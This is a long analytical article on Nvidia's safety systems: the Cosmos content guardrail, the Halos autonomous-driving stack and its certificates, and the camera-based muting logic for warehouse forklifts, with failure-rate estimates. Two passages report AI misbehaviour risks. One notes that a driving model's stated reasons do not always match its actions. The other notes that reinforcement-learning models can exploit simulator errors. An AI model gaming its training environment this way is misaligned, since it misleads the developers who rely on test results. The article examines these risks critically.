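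Much of Nvidia's influence comes through Riccardo Mariani, its head of industry safety. He led the work on TR 5469, leads the work on TS 22440 and chairs the joint group responsible for both, according to Nvidia's *Riccardo Mariani*. He also co-chairs the team that maintains the first two parts of IEC 61508. Standards bodies depend on companies to lend them experts, and a project leader cannot settle the text alone, because committees comment and vote on it. But Nvidia sells products that it promotes as supporting TR 5469 and TS 22440, so it has an interest in rules that its own hardware and monitors can satisfy. It also knows earlier than most competitors what those rules are likely to be.

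### How the Cosmos guardrail measures up

The Cosmos guardrail has no published hazard analysis, integrity level or overall failure rate. Some of its features resemble steps in the safety standards:

| Step in the standards | Nearest equivalent for the Cosmos guardrail |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of blocked content categories, with no estimate of how likely or serious each harm is |
| Integrity level | None |
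| Failure rate | Test scores for the text classifiers, but none for the whole guardrail |
| Verification | Red-team tests on more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs, with no published results |
| Control of changes | New releases, with documentation that disagrees about which text classifier is in use |

IEC 61508 concerns physical injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, and an offensive video usually causes none of these directly. Nvidia presents the guardrail as a content filter and doesn't claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for it, so the company has not broken any rule. The comparison with the standard mainly matters to a robot developer who assumes that "guardrail" means protection from moving machinery.

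Some safety-engineering practices would still improve a content filter. If none of 10,000 unsafe prompts had produced an unsafe video, the rule of three would put the miss rate for similar prompts below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Nobody outside Nvidia can do this calculation without the number of failures. Formal change control might also have caught vLLM's failure to block videos that the content filter rejects. A safety engineer would test what happens when a filter rejects content, and repeat the test after each change to the surrounding code.

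When a developer uses Cosmos to train a car's braking network, Cosmos most likely falls under level B of TR 5469. ISO 26262 also has rules for development tools, under which engineers assess whether a tool's mistake could introduce a dangerous fault and how likely they are to catch it. A Cosmos clip with the wrong stopping distance could introduce such a fault, so the developer has to show that later tests would reveal the error or produce evidence that the tool can be trusted for this job.

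A Cosmos 3 policy that moves a robot arm could well be Class III, because it has at least 4 billion learned parameters and there is no published method for verifying them. If it is, the developer cannot rely on the policy to keep people safe and needs a separate function that stops the arm when someone comes near, whatever the policy outputs.

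## How Halos is meant to keep autonomous vehicles safe

The Cosmos guardrail cannot stop a dangerous movement. In an autonomous vehicle, Halos is responsible for this, and Nvidia divides it into layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, which consists of DRIVE AGX computers in Hyperion, a vehicle design with duplicate parts. Halos OS, the system software, runs on those computers. The Alpamayo driving model then plans the car's path, and separate safety checks can override it. Halos SAFE tests the resulting system, largely in simulation, and Nvidia's inspection laboratory checks how partners have integrated the parts.

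Carmakers can use these layers at several levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but has to take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within a defined area and set of conditions.

### Guardrails before, during and after development

Nvidia's three kinds of guardrail apply at different stages. Design-time guardrails cover the safety features of the hardware and software and the way engineers develop them, according to a product listing from the reseller SoftwareOne. They also cover training, where Nvidia uses AI to filter "undesirable behaviors and biases" out of a driving model's training data, according to its May 2025 product brief. Validation-time guardrails are tests, many of them run in scenes from Omniverse and Cosmos. Deployment-time guardrails run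 in the car.

In the pedestrian example, a design-time guardrail might remove recordings of drivers who failed to give way. A validation-time guardrail would run the driving model through many simulated versions of the scene. Once a real pedestrian is in the road, only a deployment-time guardrail can help.

Nvidia needs that last kind because its newer driving models work end to end, with one network turning camera images into a planned path. Engineers could test the pedestrian detector and the planner separately in an older, modular system, but an end-to-end model has no separate detector to test. Marco Pavone, Nvidia's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, acknowledged at the Halos launch that such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

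### The computer, the vehicle platform and the operating system

The current DRIVE AGX chip is Thor, which succeeded Orin. Hyperion is a reference design that carmakers can adopt. It combines DRIVE AGX computers with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors. Hyperion 10 has two Thor chips, according to Counterpoint Research (2025). Its central computers also coordinate braking, suspension and steering, as Nvidia explains in an overview of Hyperion suppliers. A computer failure is therefore more serious than in a car where each function has its own controller.

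Nvidia (2026) introduced Halos OS on 16 March 2026. A later Nvidia post on robotaxi safety describes three layers in the car:

- Halos Core is the next generation of DriveOS. It includes a hypervisor, a layer of software that keeps programs apart so that a fault in one cannot reach the vehicle controls.
- Halos SDK connects the driving software to the sensors and the vehicle. It also schedules programs so that their timing is predictable, handles errors and records data.
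- Halos Applications contains rule-based safety functions, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring.

The hypervisor matters because one Thor chip can run the dashboard and entertainment system as well as the driving software. If a music app crashes, the brakes have to keep working. Timing also has to be predictable, because a correct braking command is of little use if it arrives a second late.

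### What the driving model proposes

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Alpamayo receives video from several cameras, a record of the car's recent movement and sometimes navigation instructions. In Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model's output is a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart:

τ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ, θᵢ)}, i = 1, …, 64

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the car's position at each point, and θᵢ is the direction it faces. The path covers about six seconds. If the model has interpreted the scene correctly, the points get closer together and end before the pedestrian.

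The model also writes a reason for its plan, for example that it is braking because someone has stepped into the road. Nvidia trained it on explanations that link each driving decision to something visible in the scene. Further training made the model's reasons 37% more consistent with its actions, so the two evidently do not always match. A safety check should therefore examine the path and not rely on the explanation.

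The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to plan a path from camera images on Thor, according to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). It saves time by writing out its reasoning only when a scene calls for it. The model is designed to run ten times a second, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). If a pedestrian appears just after the cameras capture a frame, waiting for the next frame may therefore add another 100 milliseconds.

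In the worst case, the delay is therefore 0.29 seconds, during which the car travels 4 metres. The car from the earlier example needs another 14 metres to brake on dry asphalt, so it stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian. (This leaves out any delay in the brakes themselves.) On a wet road, it needs 25 metres to brake and would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. If it had been travelling at 40 km/h, it could have stopped just in time. A good driving model therefore has to slow down beside parked cars on a wet street before anyone appears.

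*Alpamayo-R1* reports 25% fewer close encounters and 35% fewer departures from the road than a similar model that plans a path without reasoning. These gains are solid, but they come from simulation, and most of the close encounters remain. Nvidia also drove the model on city streets. The paper's summary calls this deployment successful and reports a delay of 99 milliseconds, but a successful drive is much weaker evidence of safety than a measured accident rate.

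### What the second stack can veto

A driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into steering and braking. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Nvidia's DRIVE AV has two stacks, an end-to-end AI system and a "parallel classical safety stack". In the product brief's diagram, the classical stack is modular, with its own perception, prediction and planning. A block labelled "Safety Guardrails" sits between the AI model and the controls, which receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan".

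If Alpamayo fails to detect a pedestrian and plans to continue at 50 km/h, but the modular stack has detected the pedestrian, the check should reject Alpamayo's plan and send the fallback plan to the brakes. Automatic emergency braking gives the car another chance to stop.

The diagram is a sketch, and the accompanying descriptions omit much of what an engineer would need to know, including which rules make a plan invalid, how long the check takes, how often it has rejected a plan in testing, and what happens when the two stacks disagree about whether anything is there. Braking whenever either stack detects something would increase unintended braking, just as a lower detection threshold would.

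It is also unclear how independent the stacks are. Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes perception software for DRIVE that combines traditional signal processing with deep learning, and a wider software kit that runs more than 20 neural networks. If the "classical" safety stack uses the same perception software, it relies partly on AI despite its name, and learned detectors in both stacks could miss a person in a dark raincoat. Radar and lidar would help, because they do not depend on the colour of clothing. The report lists several types of sensor and several methods for each major function, but it gives no figures for how often they fail together.

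Even a perfect veto can come too late to prevent a collision. In the wet-road example, Alpamayo may detect the pedestrian immediately and brake as hard as possible, leaving the second stack nothing to correct. The mistake was driving at 50 km/h beside parked cars in the rain. To prevent the collision, the second stack would have to reject that speed while the road still looked empty. Nvidia's descriptions do not make clear whether it does.

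### What happens if a processor fails

The safety report requires a car with Level 2 automation to hand control back to the driver when it detects a failure. A Level 3 or 4 car has to keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as standing still in a safe place. Nvidia designs the system to continue after a fault or to reconfigure itself around the failed part.

With two Thor chips, one can in principle take over when the other fails. How well this works depends partly on whether the second chip already runs the full driving software, a reduced version or something else, and on how long the switch takes. Nvidia's safety report and product brief don't give these details. If the first chip failed just as the pedestrian stepped out and the switch took half a second, the car would travel another 7 metres before braking. It would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h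 even on a dry road. A second chip that continuously prepared its own plan could avoid most of that delay.

A driverless car needs both Hyperion's two processors and DRIVE AV's two stacks because they solve different problems. A second processor does not help when Alpamayo itself misses a pedestrian.

### What the certificates cover

Nvidia's certificates and assessments come from two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The sources do not give exact dates, so the last column shows when Nvidia had reported each result.

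| What the assessor examined | Standard and result | Assessor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core automotive development process | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | May 2025 |
| DriveOS 6.0 | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | March 2025 |
| Engineering processes for chips, platforms and software | ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity | TÜV SÜD | March 2025 |
| Orin chip: concept and product | ISO 26262, ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random faults | TÜV SÜD | Undated safety report |
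| Orin board: concept only | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | Undated safety report |
| Orin chip and board as a system: concept only | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | Undated safety report |
| DRIVE AV driving software | UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems | TÜV Rheinland | March 2025 |
| Level 4 system: safety management planning and test strategy | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | TÜV Rheinland | June 2026 |

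ASIL D means something different in each row. A process certificate covers how a company writes requirements, reviews designs and tests its work. It gives good reason to expect careful engineering, but it does not prove that a particular product is safe. The certificate for DriveOS 6.0 covers a finished operating system, which can work correctly even when the driving model running on it fails to detect a pedestrian.

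The Orin chip meets ASIL D for systematic faults but only ASIL B for random ones. Two such chips could together meet an ASIL D requirement if they are independent enough, which is one reason to put two in a car. For the board and the combined system, TÜV SÜD assessed only the concept. Cars built on Hyperion 10 use Thor, which Counterpoint Research describes as safety certified, but the safety report gives assessment levels only for Orin.

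Nvidia calls Halos Core certified and compliant with ASIL D but does not name an assessor in the post that introduces its layers. The certificate in the table is for DriveOS 6.0, the previous generation, so Halos Core needs either its own certificate or an assessment of everything that has changed.

TÜV Rheinland's Level 4 assessment covered plans rather than a finished car. Its earlier assessment of DRIVE AV excluded anything a carmaker adds or changes. Nvidia's certificates can support an application to put a car on the road, but approval is a separate decision. In October 2026, Mercedes-Benz was still expecting German approval for MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the city driving assistant it developed with Nvidia.

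### What the effort figures measure

Nvidia also supports its safety claims with large numbers. The product brief lists more than 15,000 engineering years invested in vehicle safety, 7 million lines of safety-assessed code, 21 billion safety-assessed transistors and 2 million integration tests a day. Liang reported from the Automate trade show that the engineering figure had risen to 18,600 years by June 2026. The *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* gives only 1,500 engineer-years, a tenth of the figure in the brief. The lower figure is for the "automotive safety process", which may be a narrower category, or one of the numbers may be a mistake.

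These figures show that Nvidia takes the work seriously and can afford it, but they measure effort. Having more lines of software to assess does not make a car safer, and running two million tests a day reveals little if most of them repeat the same few situations.

The brief cites more than 20,000 hours of safety test data but does not include the number of failures. Even if the driving system got through all 20,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below one in about 6,700 hours with 95% confidence, which is far from what a driverless car needs.

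### How Halos SAFE is meant to build the evidence

Nvidia set out its method for closing that gap in mid-2026, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* by Topan, Anand and colleagues. The method starts from human drivers, who have a fatal crash about once every 1 million to 10 million hours. It adds a safety factor of roughly ten, for a target of one fatality per 10 million to 100 million hours. By the rule of three, proving that a car meets this target would take 30 million to 300 million hours without a fatality, and no test fleet can drive that much before the car goes on sale.

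The framework therefore divides the problem into smaller requirements. These are some of its examples, with the hours of failure-free driving that the rule of three requires:

| Requirement | Level | Target | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency braking without cause at high speed | 2 | One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| No collisions likely to cause serious injury at unprotected intersections | 2++ (advanced driver assistance) | One serious conflict in 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
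| No camera errors about obstacles that affect lane changes | 4 | One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

These targets are much easier to test, but they have to add up to the overall one. One camera error in 10,000 hours is a thousand times more frequent than even the less strict limit on fatalities. The rest of the protection has to come from elsewhere. For example, if the other sensors miss one camera error in 100, one in ten of those misses leads to a collision and one collision in ten is fatal, the result is

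10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ fatalities per hour

That meets the stricter target, but each factor needs its own evidence. As with the radar monitor, a shared cause such as heavy rain would make the real rate higher.

The framework from Topan and colleagues also requires engineers to check how failures are distributed as well as how many there are, because an average can hide failures that fall mostly on one group. They borrow an example from the safety engineer Phil Koopman. He imagined a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests, so a road worker would reasonably object to it.

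In October 2026, Nvidia announced Halos SAFE, which appears to develop the same framework, at its GTC conference in Berlin. According to Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, SAFE links simulation, tests on real hardware, road trials and monitoring of cars already in use, so that regulators can trace a safety claim back to particular tests. TÜV Rheinland and the simulation and testing companies dSPACE and IVEX helped develop the workflows. Such a record is valuable even before the results are good, because reviewers can see which claims have weak support. However, the published framework contains targets and methods but no measured failure rates.

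### Cosmos as a source of training and test scenes

To test whether a car brakes for no reason, engineers can replay recorded sensor data and count the false alarms. For the pedestrian scene, they need a closed-loop simulation, in which the scene responds to what the car does. Once the simulated car brakes, its cameras should show it approaching the pedestrian more slowly, but a recording would continue as if the car had not braked.

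Nvidia's main tool for this is NuRec, which rebuilds a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene. Engineers can then change the car's speed, make the pedestrian step out half a second later or hide the pedestrian behind a van. Cosmos Transfer changes conditions such as the weather, adding rain, snow or wildfire smoke. Starting from a real drive limits what the generative model can get wrong, because it does not have to invent the whole street.

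If Cosmos Transfer adds rain to the pictures but nobody lowers the tyre grip in the vehicle simulation, the road will look wet without being slippery, and the driving model could pass a braking test that it should fail.

Nvidia's statements differ on how far to trust such synthetic scenes. In its 2025 product brief, Nvidia describes Omniverse and Cosmos as "building physically accurate driving simulations". In its 2026 model card for Cosmos 3, it warns users not to treat the output as "physically accurate simulation", as reliable evidence of what is true or as "safety-certified decision making". These statements are partly compatible because Omniverse can supply physics that Cosmos lacks. But according to the card, Cosmos performs worse in safety-critical edge cases, among other situations, and Kani cites rare, high-risk cases as a main reason for using synthetic scenes.

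The danger is greater in testing than in training, because a good test can reveal a mistake that a driving model learned from a bad clip, but the developer may not discover an error in the test until the car is on a real road. Cosmos is involved in both training and testing, and it is also part of the driving model. *Alpamayo-R1* builds on Cosmos-Reason, and Alpamayo 2 Edge builds on the reasoning part of Cosmos 3 Edge. A kind of pedestrian that is rare in Nvidia's data might therefore be hard for Alpamayo to recognise and also rare in the scenes that Cosmos generates to test it.

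Reinforcement learning creates a related problem, because a model can learn to exploit errors in its simulator, for instance by relying on brakes that work better than real ones. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Edge by letting it drive in a simulator called AlpaGym and rewarding good driving, which improved its closed-loop performance by 48.9% over the best version without this training. Developers need tests in a different simulator and on the road to find out whether this improvement is real.

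To address these problems, Topan and colleagues require engineers to measure how realistic each simulator is before using its results as evidence. In one check, engineers rerun a recorded drive in the simulator with the same software and sensor data, then measure the difference between the two outcomes, called the realism gap. The framework includes a method for measuring this gap but no measured value for NuRec or Cosmos, so an outsider cannot tell how well a result in a generated scene predicts behaviour on a real road.

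Even a small average gap would not show that the simulator reproduces dangerous mistakes. Most recorded drives are uneventful, so a simulator can match nearly all of them and still miss the rare cases in which the car makes such a mistake. If it reproduced only 60% of those mistakes, a car that appeared to have one serious conflict in 20,000 simulated hours would have one in 12,000 hours on the road. Generated weather is also difficult to check, because there is no recording of the same street at the same moment in the rain.

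Even so, a simulator does not have to be perfect to be useful. A statistical method called control variates combines a small number of real tests with many simulated versions of the same kind of scene. If the real and simulated results have a correlation of ρ, and simulation is plentiful, the variance of the combined estimate is

1 − ρ²

times that of an estimate from the real tests alone. With a correlation of 0.9, developers need about a fifth as many real tests for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, they still need three quarters as many. The method can correct for a simulator that is consistently too optimistic, but only if developers have enough real tests to measure the relationship.

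To test generated rain, Nvidia could drive a set of streets in dry weather and again in the rain, use Cosmos Transfer to add rain to the dry recordings, and compare the driving model's mistakes in the real and generated rain. Kani writes that Nvidia turns real data into "billions of simulated miles". At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion miles is about 33 million hours, roughly the amount needed to demonstrate a rate of one fatality in 10 million hours. Nvidia could therefore simulate enough hours, but they would be evidence of that rate only to the extent that simulated failures predict real ones.

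### Evidence from the road

The best-known independent result is for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses DRIVE AV. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety organisation, tested 49 models in 2025 and named the CLA the best performer. Kani cites this result in support of Nvidia's approach. It is stronger evidence than a count of engineering years because an outside organisation tested a finished car.

The rating covers more than Nvidia's software, though. It combines four categories, including how well the car protects its occupants in a crash, which depends heavily on Mercedes-Benz's bodywork, seat belts and airbags. The most relevant categories are protection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and driver assistance. Good scores there suggest that functions such as automatic emergency braking work well in the test scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence of how Alpamayo would drive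 through a city with nobody at the wheel.

Carmakers can also prepare for standard scenarios. Nvidia's evaluation framework therefore requires a car to pass every variation of one Euro NCAP braking scenario, as well as versions with additional random changes. This better tests whether the car has learned to avoid collisions in general.

Driverless cars that run entirely on Nvidia's software do not yet have a comparable record. As of March 2026, Nvidia and Uber planned to launch their first such robotaxis in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027. In Europe, the ride-hailing company Bolt intends to deploy at least 25,000 Level 4 cars on Hyperion, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027 if regulators allow it. Potter reported that none of the European projects Nvidia presented in Berlin was running as a full commercial service in October 2026.

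Once such a fleet is on the road, it could provide evidence that is unavailable from any test programme. If Bolt's 25,000 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would cover 30 million hours in four months and 300 million in a little over three years. If there were no fatalities, the first total would be enough to demonstrate the lower of Nvidia's targets and the second the higher, provided that updates did not substantially change the driving software. Until then, passengers and pedestrians would be exposed to cars whose fatality rate nobody had confirmed.

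## How Halos for Robotics lets a machine work near people

With Halos for Robotics, Nvidia wants machines to work at full speed while nobody is close, and to slow down or stop in time when somebody is. A robot that always stops when a person comes near does little work on a busy factory floor, and its owner will be tempted to switch that protection off. Engineers also can't always make the machine too weak to injure anyone, because a forklift has to move pallets and a humanoid such as Digit has to lift loads.

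Nvidia's *Robotics Safety* describes two approaches to letting robots work near people. Inside-out safety uses sensors on the robot, while outside-in safety uses cameras around the building, which can cover blind corners. Nvidia's example of the first approach is the robot Digit, and its most detailed example of the second is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers.

### What "SIL 3 capable" means

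IGX Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, runs neural networks on its main processors. The same chip contains a separate safety processor, the Functional Safety Island, with its own power supply, clock and connections. If the AI software crashes the main processors, the island can keep running and signal the robot to stop. A microcontroller outside the chip, on the same circuit board, also monitors for faults, which gives some protection if the whole chip fails.

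Nvidia calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning that engineers can use it in a SIL 3 safety function if the rest of the function is good enough. In a February 2026 product brief, Nvidia rates the island as compatible with SIL 3 for random hardware faults, but the Thor chip as a whole only with SIL 2. It rates the development process, which guards against systematic faults, as compatible with SIL 3.

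The rating of one part is a poor guide to the safety of the whole function, because the function depends on several parts working in sequence. In the forklift system, a camera takes a picture, a neural network finds the people in it, other software merges the reports, and a small program on the safety island makes the decision. If the network misses one person in 1,000, the island's failure rate of less than once in ten million hours hardly matters. Developers can also run the decision program on the main processor, or on an ordinary server without a safety island, according to Nvidia's *Deployment Guide*.

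Sensors and motors connect to IGX Thor through the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, an Ethernet link with encryption and a SIL 2 safety protocol. Such protocols detect when messages arrive late, damaged or not at all, but they cannot detect when a neural network fails to recognise a person in an intact picture. The forklift software's setup file lists ordinary network video streams, so the protocol does not seem to cover the warehouse cameras.

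Halos Core, an operating system Nvidia adapted from one used in cars, collects hardware error reports from the chip and passes them to the island and the microcontroller. One version runs Linux alone. The other adds a hypervisor and QNX, a real-time operating system, so AI programs can run in Linux while safety programs run separately in QNX.

### How the forklift system decides when to mute

Inside a trailer, an autonomous forklift's own sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. Muting, the temporary suspension of a safety function under defined conditions, lets the forklift work at normal speed but removes the protection for anyone in the trailer. Nvidia's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, reference software that developers can adapt, uses warehouse cameras to determine when muting is acceptable.

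The perception software detects and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. It reports an event when a person enters a marked zone around the loading area, or when a person or forklift crosses a virtual tripwire at the trailer door. A program called the Safety AI Monitor checks the quality of each camera's picture.

The Safety Event Integrator then merges reports of the same event from different cameras. Nvidia's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)* lists time, place and attributes as the things it compares. With the default weights in Nvidia's *SEI Configuration*, the overall similarity of two reports is

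S = 0.4t + 0.4p + 0.2a

where t, p and a are the similarity in time, place and attributes, each from 0 to 1. The integrator merges the reports if S is at least 0.4. Suppose two cameras report a worker 30 milliseconds apart. The default tolerance is 10 milliseconds, so t is only about 0.01, but the reports still merge if they agree well on the place (p = 0.7) and the type of object (a = 1), which gives S = 0.48.

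The integrator marks events more than one second old as stale, and the decision program ignores them. This stops the forklift from acting on outdated information about the loading area, but it can also cause the program to ignore a late warning. A worker standing in the zone triggers further reports, but crossing the tripwire triggers only one.

The decision program, called the Safety Decision Maker, is a state machine: it keeps track of a few facts and applies a fixed rule to them. In Nvidia's *Integration Guide*, the rule for the forklift is

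mute if F = 1, n = 0 and R = 0

F is 1 when the forklift is in the trailer, n is the number of people in the trailer, and R is 1 when someone is in the marked zone. In every other case, the program restores the forklift's own safety function. The rule is simple enough for an engineer to check completely, but its result can still be wrong if any of the three values it receives is wrong.

### Three situations at the loading dock

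The forklift crosses the tripwire as it drives into the trailer. If nobody is in the trailer or the marked zone, the state machine mutes the forklift's safety function. The software reports the forklift's entry about two seconds late and its exit about 1.5 seconds early because it measures from the edge of the vehicle rather than its centre. Both errors are on the safe side because they shorten the time the safety function is muted.

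When a worker enters the marked zone, the cameras detect them, R becomes 1, and the state machine restores the forklift's safety function. The forklift's own sensors then have to make it slow down or stop. If the worker walks on into the trailer, R returns to 0, but the tripwire raises n to 1, so the safety function stays on.

Nvidia's sources differ on what happens when steam obscures a camera. According to the company's launch post, the monitor raises an alert and the state machine restores the safety function until conditions recover. According to the *Deployment Guide*, the state machine forces the safe state only when all the relevant cameras are invalid. If only one is invalid, the state machine discards that camera's reports and relies on the others. The post may describe the design that TÜV Rheinland inspected, and the guide may describe the software available to developers, but Nvidia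 does not explain the difference.

Discarding the reports is questionable here. A camera with a fogged lens may miss a person in the loading area, but if it detects one, someone is probably there. A safer rule would let a doubtful camera restore the safety function but not help mute it.

When all the relevant cameras fail, or the software detects certain other faults, the state machine keeps the safety function on until it receives a release request. Nvidia tells operators to check that the forklift and all people are out of the trailer and the marked zone before sending one, because the software rechecks only its own faults. But restarting the program that receives the commands also sends a release request, without operator confirmation. If the fault has cleared, the state machine accepts the request and resets its memory. A worker still in the trailer would presumably no longer be counted.

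### When the cameras miss a person

The most dangerous failure happens when a person walks into view, the detector misses them, and the monitor finds nothing wrong with the picture. The monitor looks for problems such as blockage, fogging, poor focus, abnormal brightness and lost video, according to Nvidia's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*. A sharp, well-lit picture of a worker crouching behind a pallet would pass these checks even if the detector missed the worker.

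The monitor treats a picture as "out-of-distribution" when it differs from a reference recorded by the same camera during installation, not when it differs from the pictures that trained the detector. If the dock was dim during the recording, dim pictures count as normal, even if such scenes were rare in the detector's training data. A monitor meant to catch people the detector misses would have to check the detector itself, for example by comparing its results with those of a different vision model.

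A missed tripwire crossing is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the cameras detect a worker in the marked zone but miss the worker stepping into the trailer. Once the worker has left the zone, R is 0 and n is still 0, so the state machine can mute the forklift's safety function while the worker is in the trailer with the forklift. A missed exit is safer, because n stays too high and the safety function stays on.

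A simple calculation shows how good the detection would have to be. Suppose that people enter the loading area twice an hour while muting is active, and that each of two cameras misses one entry in 1,000. These numbers are invented. If the cameras fail independently and either one can restore the safety function, the rate of dangerous misses is

2 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is twice the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶. But two cameras that feed the same detector will often miss the same person, for instance someone in dark clothing. If a tenth of each camera's misses are shared, the rate is

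2 × [0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)²] ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

As with the car's radar monitor, the shared misses account for almost all of this.

The result also depends on how the integrator treats a person whom only one camera sees. Nvidia's documentation says an event that matches no other can still reach the state machine. But Nvidia also says the integrator requires "a high confidence threshold" before it forwards events. If a developer set the integrator to require both cameras to agree, it would not report a worker whom either camera missed.

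| Assumption | Dangerous misses per hour | Multiple of the SIL 2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cameras, either can restore the safety function | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| The same, but a tenth of misses are shared | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 |
| One camera obscured and ignored | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2,000 |
| Both cameras have to report the worker | 4 × 10⁻³ | 4,000 |

The SIL limit applies to failures of the safety function, so a miss counts toward it even if the worker stays out of the forklift's way and is not hurt. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the level a real forklift needs depends on its hazard analysis.

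The cheapest improvement may be a locked gate, which requires no AI. If a gate reduced entries during muting from two an hour to two a week, the rate with shared misses would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A different type of sensor, such as radar, could reduce the shared misses.

### How far a person walks before the system reacts

Even when the cameras detect a worker, the forklift's safety function takes time to return. Nvidia's *Interpreting the Report*, a guide to the software's simulation tests, says a median delay of about 600 to 800 milliseconds is normal for detecting a person who enters the zone. It allows up to one second for the decision to restore the safety function. A worker walking briskly, at 1.6 metres per second, covers 1.0 to 1.3 metres in the normal detection delay and 1.6 metres in a full second.

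The marked zone in the simulated warehouse measures about 4.7 by 7.7 metres, according to the coordinates in Nvidia's *Test Scenarios*. Suppose a worker walks straight towards the trailer from the far edge, 4.7 metres away, just as a forklift is about to come out at 1.5 metres per second. During the one-second delay, the gap between them shrinks by 3.1 metres, to 1.6 metres. The forklift then has about half a second to detect the worker with its own sensors and stop. A worker who steps into the zone from the side, close to the trailer door, could leave even less time.

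Communication faults can make the delay much longer. By default, the integrator waits up to two seconds for a reply from the decision software before trying again, and it tries three times. One failed attempt could therefore increase a one-second delay to three seconds, long enough for the worker to walk 4.8 metres and reach the trailer.

If a program that supplies events stops working altogether, the integrator takes about 250 seconds to classify it as failed at the default setting. Developers can shorten this to 15 to 25 seconds, which is still a long time when a forklift is moving near people. Another timeout may catch the fault sooner, since the *Deployment Guide* lists outdated decisions among the faults that trigger the safe state, but the guide does not give the time limit.

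Some faults produce no alarm. The program that receives events from the perception software silently drops messages it cannot read, so a software mismatch can look the same as an empty loading area. A forklift maker could protect against many such faults by making each mute command expire after a fraction of a second unless the system renews it. Nvidia's sample receiver waits much longer by default, reporting a fault only after ten missed signals, or nearly a minute of silence. The launch commands in the guide raise this limit to about nine minutes, a setting Nvidia recommends only for demonstrations.

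### What TÜV Rheinland inspected and what Nvidia tests

TÜV Rheinland inspected the trailer-loading system as a safety concept. Such an inspection can find an overlooked hazard or a flaw in the logic before anyone builds the product, but it does not measure how often the cameras at a particular dock miss people. At the June 2026 launch, Nvidia (2026) reported that TÜV Rheinland was also inspecting IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor bridge to see whether they were ready for certification.

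The blueprint is still in early access. In the version 1.3 section of its *Release Notes*, Nvidia warns that some features "remain in an alpha state and should not be used in production". On its robotics page, however, it advertises "validated safety blueprints" that help developers reach production. Nvidia also calls the blueprint open source, but according to the release notes, the published code is under Nvidia's own licence, not an open-source one. Developers can still read the code, which makes it easier to find problems such as the discarded camera reports.

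Version 1.3 adds a second monitor, which checks whether the perception software is working. Nvidia labels it a preview and warns against using it to trigger a safe state. When this monitor reports a fault, the sample decision programs record incoming events but do not act on them. If muting is active at that moment, a report that a worker has entered may have no effect. Developers can leave the monitor out, and probably should until Nvidia changes this behaviour.

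Nvidia tests the software in a simulated warehouse, where the correct decision is known at every moment. Nvidia's *Overview* of the test tool gives two good reasons for this. No single perception result proves that the final decision was right and on time, and nobody can safely stage near misses with real workers.

The test guide gives ranges that developers should expect from a healthy run:

| Measure | Healthy range | What it allows |
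|---|---|---|
| Entries into the zone that the software detects | At least 95% | One miss in 20 entries |
| Time with the safety function on, when it should be | At least 95% | Up to 3 minutes of wrongful muting per hour |
| Longest delay before restoring the safety function | At most 1 second | 1.6 metres of walking |
| Longest delay before muting it | At most 5 seconds | Some lost work, but no added danger |

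Nvidia says these ranges are guidance for reading a test, not acceptance criteria or benchmark results. They are far from what a safety function needs. With two entries an hour, a 5% miss rate means one missed worker every ten hours, a rate 100,000 times the SIL 2 limit. The test also counts an entry as detected if the report comes within three seconds, and a worker could cross the zone in that time.

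The guide also describes a known fault. On long runs, the software's internal state can drift until the software wrongly mutes the safety function, particularly while the forklift is in the trailer. Nvidia plans a fix and, for now, restarts the software between test runs. The standard runs last 5 to 20 minutes, but a warehouse shift lasts hours, so a developer has to test for this drift over a full shift.

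The five standard scenarios differ only in how three simulated people move. The building, cameras and forklift controls stay the same, so good results would not show how well the system works at a different dock. Testers would need about 3,000 varied entries without a miss to demonstrate even the miss rate of one in 1,000 from the calculation, and about six million to demonstrate the SIL 2 limit at two entries an hour.

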